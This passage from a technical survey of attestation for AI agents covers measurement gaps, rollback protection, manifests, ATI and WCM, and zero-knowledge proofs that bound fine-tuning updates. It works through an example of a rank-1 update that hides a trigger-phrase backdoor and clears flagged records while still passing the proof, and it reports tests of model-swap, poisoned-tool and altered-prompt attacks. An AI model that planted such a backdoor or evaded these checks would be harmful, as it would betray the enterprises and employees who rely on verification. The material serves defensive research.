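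Bodea and colleagues treat every component as untrusted until the service has measured it. After that, they assume that the component behaves according to its measurement, and they do not try to defend against a later compromise. This assumption is reasonable for weights that no running program can write to, but it is weaker for an agent's code. The agent reads web pages and tool replies that an attacker may have written, and an attacker who exploits a bug in the running program can change what it does without changing the stored digest.

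An attacker could also change a component and restore it between two requests. The condition would hold for both requests, and both reports would be correct, but in the meantime the altered version could have copied confidential data or planted false entries in the agent's long-term memory. A user who cares about such effects needs the component to stay unchanged throughout the period from t₀ to t₂.

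The stored digest needs protection too. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2023) gives a method for finding every component that could tamper with a measurement on its way to the verifier, and every combination of changes that would remove all trace of a bad result. The verifier knows in advance how the evidence should be arranged and would notice a missing or rearranged part, so an attacker has reason to change only the measured value.

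In Omega's design, the custodians of M1 are the software at the middle privilege level and the monitor above it. The prototype lacks these privilege levels, so M1 has more custodians there. Reuse also exposes the digest to each custodian for longer, since a stored digest may be exposed for weeks instead of the milliseconds it takes the service to sign one immediately.

### Recording when a component last changed

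One could simply measure everything again at short intervals. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, calculated what this would cost on a microcontroller, the kind of tiny processor found in sensors. Checking 4 kilobytes of program memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. Suppose that malware needs a million cycles to install itself, do its work and erase itself. To be sure of catching it, the device can run its normal program for less than a million cycles between checks. The normal program then gets at most

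1/(1 + 3.6) = 21.7%

of the processor's time.

If Omega hashed the analyst's large base model once a minute, at 15.6 seconds per hash, it would spend about a quarter of the time hashing. An attacker could still run a different model for about 44 seconds by swapping it in just after one check and restoring the original before the next.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose RATA (Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance), which records when program memory last changed. A small hardware module monitors the processor's signals and saves the current time in a reserved location whenever it detects a write to program memory. Software can read this location, but trying to write to it resets the device. The location is part of the memory the device attests, so the authenticated answer covers the time as well as the program.

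The verifier then makes two checks:

t_last < t₀ and measurement = reference value.

Here t_last is the recorded time, and t₀ is the start of the period the verifier cares about. If both checks pass, the program is correct and has been unchanged since t₀. The checks also detect malware that erases itself, because erasing is a write.

This version needs a trustworthy clock, which many microcontrollers lack. A second version uses the verifier's random challenges (nonces) instead of the time. When the verifier sends a challenge, the hardware saves it only if the memory has changed since the previous attestation. Suppose the device has saved Monday's challenge. If nothing changes before Tuesday's challenge, the device still reports Monday's. On Wednesday, malware installs itself and then restores the original program. When the verifier sends a challenge on Thursday, the hardware saves it. The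 program's contents look correct, but the new saved challenge shows that something wrote to memory after Tuesday's check. The device has to authenticate the verifier's requests, since an attacker could otherwise resend Monday's challenge after a change and make the memory look untouched.

Once the verifier has confirmed a program's contents, most later attestations only need to cover the recorded time, so the work no longer grows with the size of the memory. Differential attestation has the same advantage, but Omega assumes that nothing has changed, whereas RATA provides evidence that nothing has. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved their design secure based on an existing attestation scheme, and used an automatic checker to verify that the hardware module has the properties the proof requires.

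RATA would not work for the compliance analyst as it stands. It requires additional hardware, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues designed it for devices with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory and no virtual memory. It also monitors only program memory, because those devices cannot execute anything stored elsewhere. A language model's weights are data, and changing them alters the agent's behaviour without changing any program.

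Omega might be able to implement the idea in software. The trusted monitor could keep the weights read-only and record the time of each write it permits. Each report could then include the time of the last change with the digest. If the enterprise approved version 2 on Tuesday at noon and the report gave Thursday as the last change, the enterprise would know to ask for a new measurement. The time alone would not distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, so the service would still have to hash the adapter after every recorded change.

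### Preventing changes after measurement

*Wallet* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents changes after measurement. It comes from the same group at the Technical University of Munich as Omega and also uses differential attestation. Wallet runs serverless functions, which are short programs that a cloud provider starts on demand and often finish within milliseconds. Attesting an entire confidential VM for each function would take longer than running it.

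Wallet builds its functions from templates, each containing a ready-to-run environment such as the Python interpreter with its libraries. The trusted monitor verifies the template's digest, lets the template initialise and then makes its memory read-only. Each function runs in a small isolated process that shares the template's memory. If the function tries to write to a shared page, the processor interrupts it and the monitor gives it a private copy of that page (copy-on-write). The original page never changes, so the monitor can keep using the template's digest.

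The digest describes the template file, while the read-only memory contains the template's state after it has run and initialised. The two are therefore not byte-for-byte identical. The private copies can change during a run, so Wallet creates a new process if the next request comes from a different user. This prevents an earlier user's changes from carrying over.

Starting a function for the first time requires measuring the monitor and a template of about 60 megabytes, which takes around 1.1 seconds. When an environment is already loaded, only the function, its input and its output need measuring, which takes about 0.25 milliseconds. Much of this difference comes from slow hashing, because the prototype does not use the processor's built-in support for it. At Wallet's rate of about 55 megabytes per second, measuring the analyst's base model would take almost five minutes and its adapter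 one second. The end-to-end speeds exclude measurement time, as in the Omega study.

Wallet's attestation also differs from Omega's in who checks what:

| | Omega | Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Who attests the platform | Each user | The function's provider |
| Who compares components with reference values | The user, from the report | The monitor, using the provider's policy, before the function runs |
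| Treatment of later changes | Assumes that there are none | Read-only memory and private copies |
| Privilege levels in the prototype | Missing | Present |
| Coverage of GPUs and language models | Yes | No |

In Wallet, the provider first attests the monitor, then gives it a private key for the function and a policy listing the permitted digests. The monitor loads a template or function only if its digest is in the policy. This would suit the compliance analyst, since a wrong adapter would never process employee data. Sabanic and colleagues also require users to make a test call and check its report before they send anything confidential.

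The monitor signs each report with the function's private key, which the provider also has, so a dishonest provider could sign a false report on another machine. Sabanic and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that users trust the provider. That assumption fits an enterprise that writes its own agent, but not a user who rents an agent and wants evidence against the company that supplies it.

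Sabanic and colleagues also used Tamarin, and proved that secret data stay secret and that an accepted result comes from the expected template, function and input. Their model follows the protocol from the first key exchange to the final report, whereas Bodea and colleagues treated the phases separately. The model also includes a check that a user can reach the point of accepting a result, because a faulty model in which nobody ever accepts one would trivially satisfy the property about accepted results. The analysis also showed that anyone who obtains a function's private key can decrypt all earlier requests to it that they have recorded. Sabanic and colleagues leave this weakness to future work.

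Wallet's approach would give Omega a clear rule for updating adapters. When version 2 arrives, the service would load it beside version 1 instead of overwriting it, hash the new copy and make it read-only. New requests would use version 2, while requests already running would finish on version 1. The service would then unload the old copy and delete L1. The analyst would briefly need an extra 55 megabytes of memory, which is small compared with a 16-gigabyte base model.

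The rule is harder to enforce on the GPU. Wallet relies on the CPU's control over its own memory, and Sabanic and colleagues did not extend it to GPUs. Omega generates answers from a copy of the weights in GPU memory. The encrypted channel keeps the cloud operator from accessing that copy, but the language-model service can still write to it. The adapter therefore stays unchanged after measurement only if the service's code does not modify it, so the manifest has to cover that code as well as the weights.

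## Reading the report when a version changes

When the enterprise deploys version 2 of its adapter, the next report contains a digest the verifier hasn't received before. A planned update, a deployment mistake and an attack all produce a new digest, so the digest alone doesn't show which happened. The verifier has to establish that the report is genuine, then work out the cause from what the manifest records about each approved version.

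### The order of the checks

Mao and Chang (2025), in *PDRIMA*, describe an attestation system for ARM TrustZone, a TEE common in embedded devices. The system has nothing to do with AI agents, but its order of verification carries over: first the signature, then the nonce, then the measurements. For the compliance analyst this becomes four steps:

1. Signatures and platform status. The enterprise follows the signature on the hardware report through AMD's certificates to a root certificate it already trusts, and does the same with the GPU's report and NVIDIA's certificates. It checks that nobody has revoked a certificate in either chain and that the firmware is recent enough for its policy.
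2. Nonce and channel. The enterprise hashes the GPU's report and the public key it received, then looks for both hashes and its own nonce in the hardware report. For each later request, it checks that the differential report contains that request's nonce, and that the hashes of the input and the answer match the text it sent and received.
3. Components. It compares each digest with the reference values for that component.
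4. Combination. It checks that its policy allows these particular versions to run together.

If either of the first two steps fails, the operator could have made up every digest in the report, so the enterprise has no evidence about the adapter. If both succeed and the third step fails, that failure is evidence of an unexpected component. If the verifier compared digests first, a forged report might send engineers looking for a bad adapter.

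The third step must also detect missing entries. If the operator left out the adapter's line, the remaining digests would all match, so the verifier must check that there is exactly one digest for every component in the manifest.

The enterprise should decide in advance which platform states it accepts. Li and colleagues had to relax their policy before any normal boot could pass. An enterprise that makes this choice during an outage may accept more states than it meant to.

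In Mao and Chang's system, the party that challenges the device doesn't hold the reference values, so it forwards the evidence to a trusted third party and accepts that party's verdict. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model. It would let several departments use the compliance analyst without each keeping a copy of the manifest, but none could get a verdict while the third party was offline.

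### Two reports for two versions

Suppose the enterprise checks one report on Monday and another on Tuesday, after someone installs version 2 of the adapter. The manifest still lists only version 1. The digests below are invented and shortened. The settings line covers the adapter's scale and targets along with the decoding settings.

Monday's report:

| Component | Digest in the report | Reference value | Match |
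|---|---|---|---|
| Code image | 3fa9…c21e | 3fa9…c21e | yes |
| Base model | 81d0…7b44 | 81d0…7b44 | yes |
| Adapter | e65b…09af | e65b…09af | yes |
| Settings | b40e…6615 | b40e…6615 | yes |

Tuesday's report:

| Component | Digest in the report | Reference value | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code image | 3fa9…c21e | 3fa9…c21e | yes |
| Base model | 81d0…7b44 | 81d0…7b44 | yes |
| Adapter | 2c17…d8f3 | e65b…09af | no |
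| Settings | b40e…6615 | b40e…6615 | yes |

The nonce and the hashes of the input and the answer also differ between the two days, as they would even without an update. A verifier therefore can't just compare two whole reports.

Tuesday's table narrows the problem to one 55-megabyte file, and the enterprise knows whom to ask, because its own developers supply the adapter.

### What a single digest would show

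A report could instead contain one digest over everything:

D = H(C ‖ M ‖ L ‖ S),

where C, M, L and S are the digests of the code, the base model, the adapter and the settings. On Monday D might be 9d72…1ac0, and on Tuesday 47be…f308. The enterprise would learn that something had changed, but not which component or which supplier to ask.

It could try to find out by searching. Suppose it has kept the digests of three code releases, two base models, five adapters and two sets of settings. These form

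3 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 60 combinations,

and hashing all 60 takes almost no time, because the input is only 192 bytes each time. If one of them produces 47be…f308, the enterprise has identified every component. But if Tuesday's adapter is a file it has never seen, none of the 60 will match, and the search can't show which component is the unknown one.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes the identity of an Omega agent as a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration. Agents include this commitment in their messages so that peers can verify the sender before working with it. A single value works well for this because it is short and a peer can check it with one comparison. But if the record-lookup agent has only the analyst's old value, it will refuse the retrained analyst, and it can't tell whether the adapter or the code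 changed.

An attester can give the verifier both a short value and the detail by sending the list of digests along with the value computed from it. The OpenSSF model signatures that NVIDIA uses have this structure. Mao and Chang group their measurements into four registers, for the operating-system kernel, built-in components, loaded applications and runtime events. An unexpected value in the third register points to the loaded applications, and the verifier can then find the specific application in the log. A Merkle tree extends the same idea to the parts of a single file.

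### Approved updates and unapproved changes

Tuesday's mismatch is harmless if the enterprise planned the update and forgot to add the new digest, L2, to the manifest. The enterprise can avoid such false alarms by updating in three stages. First, it adds L2 to the manifest before anyone deploys the file. It then accepts both L1 and L2 while servers switch over and running requests finish, because dropping L1 at the start would make it reject genuine reports from servers that had not yet switched. It stops accepting L1 once no server uses version 1.

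If nobody at the enterprise recognises the digest, the verifier should reject the report and the enterprise should stop sending data. Since Omega delivers its report with the answer, the unknown adapter has already processed at least one request by then. The enterprise therefore also has to find out which requests produced reports with the new digest and what data those requests contained.

The enterprise then needs to find the file itself. An engineer may have saved the same weights in another format, or a training job may have published an unfinished version. To check for these causes, the enterprise can hash its own recent builds and look for 2c17…d8f3. A match identifies the file. If no build matches, the enterprise has to get a copy from the operator, and that copy is useful only if its digest matches the one in the report.

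### Rollback to an older version

Suppose a tester finds that version 1 of the adapter sometimes repeats salaries from its training data, and version 2 fixes this. An attacker who controls the storage can put version 1 back without forging anything, because it is a genuine file that the enterprise once approved. The report passes if the manifest still lists L1, the digest of version 1.

Mao and Chang guard against rollback by adding a minimum version to each reference entry:

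entry = ⟨component identifier, expected digest, minimum version⟩

Their system rejects a component if its digest differs from the expected one or if its version number is below the minimum. With only one expected digest per entry, an older file would usually fail the digest comparison anyway, so the minimum is a second barrier. It matters more for the compliance analyst, whose manifest may list several digests at once. The rule for an adapter with digest x is then

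accept x only if x is in the approved list and version(x) ≥ minimum version.

Once the enterprise raises the minimum to 2, the verifier rejects L1 even if somebody forgot to delete it from the list.

The verifier has to get the version number by looking up the digest in the signed manifest. If it relied on a number the server supplied separately, an attacker could label the old file "version 2".

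An attacker can also roll back the manifest, because the enterprise's signature on last month's manifest is still valid and that manifest lists version 1 as acceptable. The manifest therefore needs its own version number, and the verifier has to store the highest one it has seen and reject any manifest with a lower one.

A minimum version also lets the verifier detect an update that never reached a running application, which can happen in Omega. With the minimum set to 2, the verifier rejects the first report that still lists L1.

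The enterprise itself may want to return to an older, safe version, for example because version 2 makes more mistakes. It can list the old digest again under a new number, such as version 3. The file and its digest stay the same, but the version number is higher, so the minimum version number never has to go down.

Mao and Chang built a prototype on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. For the smallest application they tested, loading took 63 milliseconds normally, 80 with measurement, and 88 when the device also compared the digest and version with its reference list. They evaluated only speed and did not test an attempted rollback. They build the reference list into the signed operating-system image, which protects the list, but every change to it requires a new image. This design suits a device whose software rarely changes better than an agent with frequent adapter updates.

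### Withdrawing approval

An enterprise may also discover a flaw in its current version and have to withdraw approval before a replacement is ready. The adapter's bytes don't change, so the reports before and after the withdrawal contain the same digest and differ only in the verdict.

The withdrawal takes effect when it reaches the verifiers. If ten departments each keep a copy of the manifest, a department that misses the notice will go on accepting L2. An expiry time limits the delay. If copies expire after 24 hours, a department can accept L2 for at most 24 hours after the withdrawal. A five-minute expiry would be safer, but an outage of the server that distributes the manifest would then stop the analyst within five minutes.

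Mao and Chang's design has two copies of the reference values, one with the third party that gives the verdict and one in the device's image. The third party could reject a withdrawn component at the next challenge, but the device would keep loading it until somebody installed a new image.

The enterprise also needs to check past answers. If it has kept its reports, it can search them for L2 to find every summary produced with the flawed adapter. A single digest over all components would make this search harder, because the digest would change with every code release and settings change, even when L2 stayed the same.

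### Combinations that nobody tested

If the enterprise keeps a separate list of approved digests for each component, the verifier will accept any combination of them, tested or not, and none of these rules prevents this. In the earlier example, the enterprise keeps 12 reference values, for three code releases, two base models, five adapters and two sets of settings. These allow 60 combinations. If the enterprise has tested six of them, the verifier will also accept the 54 untested ones.

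The pairing of base model and adapter is the riskiest, because an adapter is an addition to one particular set of weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in base model M1, and an adapter trained on M1 subtracts 0.20, giving 0.30. In a newer base model, M2, the same weight is 0.10, so the old adapter changes it to −0.10. M1 and M2 have matrices of the same shape, so the adapter loads without an error, and M2 and the adapter both have approved digests. But nobody has trained or tested the combined weights, and behaviour that the enterprise had checked on M1, such as leaving salaries out of summaries, may be lost.

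This can happen by accident when one team upgrades the base model before another has retrained the adapter. An attacker who controls the storage can also cause it deliberately by choosing the worst combination of individually approved files.

The remedy is to approve whole releases. The manifest would contain rows such as (C1, M1, L1, S1) and (C2, M2, L3, S1), and the verifier would accept a report only if its four digests appear together in one row. The attestation service still measures and stores each component separately, so this rule requires no extra hashing. The enterprise can number the releases and apply the minimum version to the whole release, which also prevents an attacker from combining an old adapter with new code.

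A single digest D has an advantage here because a list of its approved values contains only whole combinations. A report with separate digests and a policy on releases provides the same protection and also shows which component changed.

### Refusing the request

Existing systems differ in what they do after a mismatch. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain describe a monitor that refuses the request before the language model runs if the agent's model, system prompt or one particular tool differs from the approved version. They tested it in a simulated federation of eight organisations whose agents handle student records. They ran 75 trials of each attack, repeating each of five wordings three times on each of five language models, before excluding any for errors.

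| Attack | Stopped without these comparisons | Stopped with them |
|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool replaces the approved one | 81% | 100% |
| Somebody alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The first column shows how well an agent's own caution protects it. The language models often refused to act on a poisoned tool's output and sometimes refused an altered prompt. They never stopped the model swap, because the substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the work. The second column is less informative, since a program that compares two values will catch every difference between them. It mainly confirms that the monitor performs the comparison in the right place. Legitimate tasks succeeded in 92% of trials with the full system and 91% without it.

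The full system, which also checks certificates and permissions, raised the share of attacks stopped across 14 attack types from 43% to 84%. Nguyen and Husain did not run three of the 14 in every configuration and inferred the missing values. For the other 11, the share rose from 40% to 80%.

The paper acknowledges that these comparisons are unsigned and made in the agent's own process, so they can't guarantee anything against an attacker who controls the host, as the cloud operator does in the compliance case. The monitor also checks an agent only when a request first enters the federation, so it doesn't check the agents the request reaches later.

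The comparisons are also less strict than comparing digests of each component. The monitor identifies the tool by its module and function name, so an edited function that kept both names would probably pass. The model comparison presumably also relies on a name, because the tested models include GPT-4o mini, whose weights aren't public. The monitor doesn't check adapters.

Nguyen and Husain separately released an installable package. With it, the calling agent's host signs a report, and the receiving organisation compares the report with an approved configuration. The caller's organisation writes that configuration, so the receiver learns whether the agent matches what its owner approved. The receiver still has to decide whether to trust the owner's choice. The test results come from the simulation, not this package.

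### Withholding the decryption key

Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a specification from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, applies earlier, before the server can read the weights. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a September 2026 Agentic AI Foundation article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains the procedure. The model's builder and a custodian sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. The weights travel encrypted. To run them, a server requests a fresh challenge from the custodian's key broker and returns attestation evidence tied to the challenge and to a temporary public key. The broker sends the model's key only if all checks pass, and encrypts it so that only this server can read it.

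The broker uses a manifest it fixed in advance and ignores any the server supplies, because an outdated manifest would also have valid signatures.

Siddique ran the public example with two requests. The broker released the key for the request with the approved measurement and refused the one with a different measurement, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". This tests only the decision rule, because the example used synthetic evidence, a placeholder key and no secure hardware, and it loaded no weights. The project's 91 conformance tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. The evidence for real hardware is the vendor's own account. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports OPAQUE's claim that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers.

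WCM handles withdrawal by making permission temporary. If the server doesn't renew it at set intervals, the server must stop serving and erase the key. The broker can't erase the key remotely, so the measured software on the server has to do it. Agentic AI Foundation cautions that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has left the machine's memory.

Withholding a key mainly protects the owner of the weights. In Siddique's words, "WCM protects the model from the customer". An operator doesn't need the key to replace the approved model with a cheaper one, because the substitute isn't encrypted. The enterprise could use such a broker to keep its adapter away from unapproved servers, but it would still need the attestation report to know which adapter produced an answer.

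### Recording the result for others

A verdict is more useful if auditors and other organisations can read it. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format for such records. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OPAQUE developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. It also reports that the Linux Foundation announced in August that it would provide vendor-neutral governance for the format.

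The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) lists the model's provider, name, version and weights digest. It also includes the runtime measurement, a hash of the policy, a hash and count of the tool calls, and the verifier's verdict. A signature covers the whole record.

The sample has no separate field for an adapter. If the compliance analyst's weights digest covered only the base model, Monday's and Tuesday's records would have identical model entries. If it covered the base model and the adapter together, the entry would change, but a reader couldn't tell which of the two was new. TRACE bases its model entries on existing formats for listing an AI system's components, so an implementer could perhaps use those formats to add the adapter. TRACE is still a draft, and its developers warn that it may change before version 1.0. The *Agent Manifest SDK*, an early release from the same project,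 agentrust-io, anchors ten artifacts that define an agent at deployment, including the system prompt, the policy, the tools and the model's identity.

A stored verdict can also go out of date. If the enterprise withdraws L2 on Friday, a record from Tuesday still contains the verdict "affirming", which was correct when the verifier issued it. An auditor needs the adapter's digest and the withdrawal date to know that the answer came from an adapter the enterprise no longer trusts.

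## Proving how far the weights moved or how the model behaves

A new digest doesn't show whether the compliance analyst's adapter changed by one bit or completely. The enterprise can find out by opening its own file and comparing the weights. An outsider who has only the digest of a secret model can't make that comparison, and a matching report doesn't show what kind of model is running.

An outsider can use cryptographic proofs to check how an update changed the weights, or whether a secret adapter computed its output correctly. Somebody has to test a secret model to learn how it behaves, and a TEE can attest to the result.

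### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the data but conceals them. The commitment mixes in secret random numbers, because anyone could test a guess at the data against a plain digest. The verifier then asks for the result of a calculation at a random point that the prover couldn't have predicted. If the statement is false, the answer will almost certainly be wrong. The proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the data could fake a realistic record of the exchange, because a record that can be faked this way can't contain any information about the data. The prover usually derives the random point by hashing its own commitments, so the two parties don't need to be online at the same time.

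### Fine-tuning integrity

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, use such proofs to limit how a model may change. A trusted provider releases a base model W₀ with a commitment to it. An untrusted fine-tuner produces a new model W* and publishes a commitment to that. The verifier, perhaps a regulator, sets a policy for the update

Δ = W* − W₀,

which is the subtraction that differential attestation never performs. An honest fine-tuner's proof must always pass, and a fine-tuner who breaks the policy must have only a negligible chance of passing. The proof must reveal nothing except that the update complies. It must also stay short even if the model is very large.

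The policy can set any of three limits for each weight matrix:

- Bounded norm: √(Σ Δᵢⱼ²) ≤ ε, so the change as a whole is small.
- Low rank: Δ is a sum of at most r terms, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. A LoRA adapter of rank r always gives such an update.
- Few altered parameters: at most k entries of Δ differ from zero.

### A 3 by 3 example

Suppose a fine-tuner changes a small matrix by

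```
 2  −2   4
−2   2  −4
 1  −1   2
```

Every row is a multiple of (1, −1, 2), so Δ is the column (2, −2, 1) times that row and has rank 1. Δ passes a policy that allows rank 1 but would fail one that allows at most five altered parameters, because all nine entries changed.

To prove the rank, the fine-tuner uses the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial, P(X, Y) = Σ Δᵢⱼ XⁱYʲ, with rows and columns numbered from zero. Because Δ is a column times a row, P splits into two factors:

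P(X, Y) = (2 − 2X + X²)(1 − Y + 2Y²).

The fine-tuner commits to the polynomials of both models and to the two factors before learning the test point. Suppose the point is X = 3, Y = 2. The factors are then 5 and 7, and the difference between the two models' polynomials is 35, so the proof passes. The verifier sees values at this one point but not the matrices.

If the fine-tuner had also raised the bottom right entry from 2 to 3, Δ would have rank 2, and the difference would be 35 + 3² × 2² = 71. Choosing other factors wouldn't help, because no single pair has a product equal to the polynomial of a rank-2 matrix, and any pair's product would match that polynomial at only a small share of points. For matrices of up to 4096 by 4096, with arithmetic modulo a 256-bit prime, Shang and colleagues put the chance of an accidental match below 2⁻²⁴³.

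The same update can carry a backdoor. Suppose the matrix turns three features of an employee's record into scores for "compliant", "suspicious" and "unclear", and that the third feature is 1 only when the record contains a certain phrase. Let the base matrix W₀ be

```
1  0  0
1  2  0
0  0  0
```

A record with features (1, 1, 0) gets the scores (1, 3, 0), so the analyst flags it as suspicious. The update adds nothing to these scores, because 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the phrase appears, the features are (1, 1, 1) and the update adds (4, −4, 2). The scores become (5, −1, 2) and the analyst clears the record, even though the proof that the update has rank 1 is still valid.

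A limit on the norm makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The norm of Δ is √54, or about 7.3. Multiplying the update by 0.3 reduces its norm to 2.2. The scores with the phrase are then (2.2, 1.8, 0.6), so the analyst still clears the record. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits how the parameters change, not how the model behaves. A bound on the norm does imply a bound on the change in output, but they warn that the implied bound can be very loose and recommend testing behaviour separately.

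### Proving a small norm or few changes

To prove that at most k parameters were altered, the fine-tuner commits to a list of changes, and the verifier checks a random weighted sum. Suppose the fine-tuner lists adding 5 to the second of four weights but has also added 1 to the fourth. With random multipliers of 3, 7, 2 and 9, the listed change gives 7 × 5 = 35, but the weighted difference between the two models is 35 + 9 × 1 = 44, so the check fails. Additional zero-knowledge proofs show that the list has at most k entries, without revealing which weights it contains.

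The test for the norm adds up the entries of Δ with random plus and minus signs. For an update (3, 4), whose norm is 5, the possible sums are 7, 1, −1 and −7, and their root mean square is also 5. A large update therefore tends to give large sums. The fine-tuner proves that each of, say, 40 such sums is below a threshold.

For each limit, Shang and colleagues ran 500 trials with an update that violated it. Every rank-16 update presented as rank 8 failed verification, as did every change to 500 parameters presented as a change to 100, and 498 of the 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit. No honest update failed.

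The result for the norm is hard to reconcile with the published formula. With 40 sums and the stated error rate of 0.005, the threshold is about 4.4ε. A sum from an update of norm 1.5ε exceeds that threshold only about 0.3% of the time, so roughly 13% of these updates should fail, not the reported 99.6%. The written proof appears to use a bound on how often the sums are large as if it were a bound on how often they are small. Until someone resolves this, the norm proof deserves less confidence than the other two. Averaging the squares of the sums would probably work better, since the average would be about 2.25 times as high for an update of norm 1.5ε as for one at the limit.

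### What the proofs cost

The largest test on a named model used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, after LoRA training at rank 8.

| Part of GPT-2 | Limit | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 attention matrices | Rank 8 | 106 KB | 0.96 ms | 1.4 min |
| 24 feed-forward matrices | Norm 3.0 | 1.6 MB | 9.4 ms | 4.6 min |
| Token embedding | 200 altered parameters | 30 KB | 0.10 ms | 12.4 s |
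| Total | | 1.7 MB | 10.5 ms | 6.2 min |

Sending the full difference between the models would have revealed that difference and taken 216 MB. When the researchers lowered the limit from rank 8 to rank 4, every attention matrix failed, as they should have. The layers without an adapter had also changed, and the norms of those changes were between 0.3 and 2.9. Ordinary LoRA training leaves those layers frozen, so the experiment must have altered more than the adapter.

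These times come from a Python prototype with simulated polynomial commitments, and the real cryptography would add to them. They still show how running time scales with matrix size. Verification time stays constant, while proving time rises with the number of entries, from 1.8 seconds for a 1024 by 1024 matrix to 28.6 seconds for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, both at rank 8. At that rate, the compliance analyst's 128 attention matrices would take about 38 minutes to prove on one core. Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, took about 11 hours to prove the norm of a single 4096 by 4096 update, while the specialised method took 19 seconds. The Groth16 proof was smaller, at 192 bytes against 67 kilobytes.

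Shang and colleagues also report that, for a transformer with 7 billion parameters, the proof is 3.8 MB, takes 8.2 minutes to generate on an A100 GPU and takes 310 milliseconds to verify. The verification time is puzzling because they describe thousands of separate proofs that take 5 to 14 milliseconds each, which would add up to many seconds if verified one by one.

They also argue that short proofs require some structure in the update. For example, if a policy allows any quarter of the weights to change, the proof must grow in proportion to the model. This applies only to proofs meant to withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't rule out Groth16's 192-byte proofs. The argument also has a gap, because one party generates a proof without knowing the updated weights, although the paper's definition requires them for generating a proof.

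### When a proof of rank is useful

If the analyst's adapter arrives as a separate file, the enterprise hardly needs a proof of rank. A measured loader that checks the shapes of A and B, as in the service by Li and colleagues, already guarantees that the update has rank 32 or less. A proof is more useful when the adapter has been merged into the base model, because it would show whether the merged model differs from the approved base by an adapter or by a full retraining, which the digest F2 doesn't show.

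Merging also involves rounding, which can raise a matrix's rank. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) has rank 1, but rounding its entries to one decimal place changes 0.25 to 0.2 or 0.3 and raises the rank to 2. The polynomial check does not allow for rounding errors, so an honestly merged model could fail it. For GPT-2, the researchers reported an "effective rank" of 8, a measure that ignores tiny deviations. They leave mixed-precision updates to future work.

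Shang and colleagues suggest agreeing on the policy before training starts, matching the rank limit to the adapter's rank, and setting the norm limit at two to three times the norm seen in trial runs. Too tight a limit rejects honest updates, but loosening it lets an attacker change the weights more.

### ZKLoRA

Roy, Potash and Villagra (2025), in *ZKLoRA*, consider a sale. A buyer has a public base model and wants to know whether a contributor's adapter works with it. The contributor won't hand over the adapter before payment. Their protocol has three steps:

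1. The buyer runs the base model on test data of its choice. At each matrix that the adapter modifies, the buyer sends the current input x to the contributor, who returns BAx. The buyer adds this to its own result, W₀x.
2. For each modified matrix, the contributor generates a zero-knowledge proof that the returned numbers follow from x and the secret matrices.
3. The buyer verifies the proofs and rejects the whole adapter if any of them fails.

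The proofs cover the adapter's arithmetic. Roy and colleagues say the protocol ensures that the adapter "works as claimed", but a badly trained adapter would produce equally valid proofs, so the buyer has to judge its quality from the answers. The published algorithm also doesn't make the contributor commit to the adapter beforehand, so the buyer would need another way to check that the file it later receives is the one it tested. Committing to the base model's intermediate results, a step towards verifying the whole computation, is future work.

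The exchange in step 1 can reveal the update BA, even though the proofs don't reveal A or B. For the 3 by 3 update above, a buyer could send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and receive its three columns. For a matrix with 4096 inputs, 4096 such requests reveal all of BA, and the buyer can then use the adapter without paying. The benchmark used three sequences of five tokens, or 15 vectors per matrix, so about 270 batches of that size would reveal BA. The contributor therefore has to limit the number of requests and refuse unnatural inputs. The contributor sees every x, so the buyer's data are exposed too.

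| Base model | Modified matrices | Parameters per matrix | Setup per matrix | Proof per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 24 | 24,576 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 163,840 | 57.4 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 147,456 | 54.9 | 46.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 327,680 | 86.1 | 73.7 |

Roy and colleagues give no unit for the last two columns, but it is presumably seconds. The times depend much more on the adapter's size than on the base model's, so the 70-billion-parameter model is no slower per matrix than the 8-billion-parameter one. Verification takes one to two seconds per matrix. The compliance analyst's adapter has 128 pairs of A and B matrices, with about 213,000 parameters per pair. By interpolation, setup and proofs would take roughly four hours if they ran one after another, and verification would take two to four minutes. Each proof applies to particular inputs,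 so a new request would need new proofs, which would take about two hours even if the setup could be reused. The method therefore suits a test before purchase better than everyday service.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a different system with a nearly identical name, zkLoRA, in which the prover shows that it carried out the fine-tuning computation correctly, without revealing the model or the training data. Other developers are trying to prove the computation of entire answers. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports one vendor's early results of 53 tokens per second on a single H100 GPU, with verification in under 0.7 seconds, but the vendor did not publish the proving time or the memory required.

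### Certified test results

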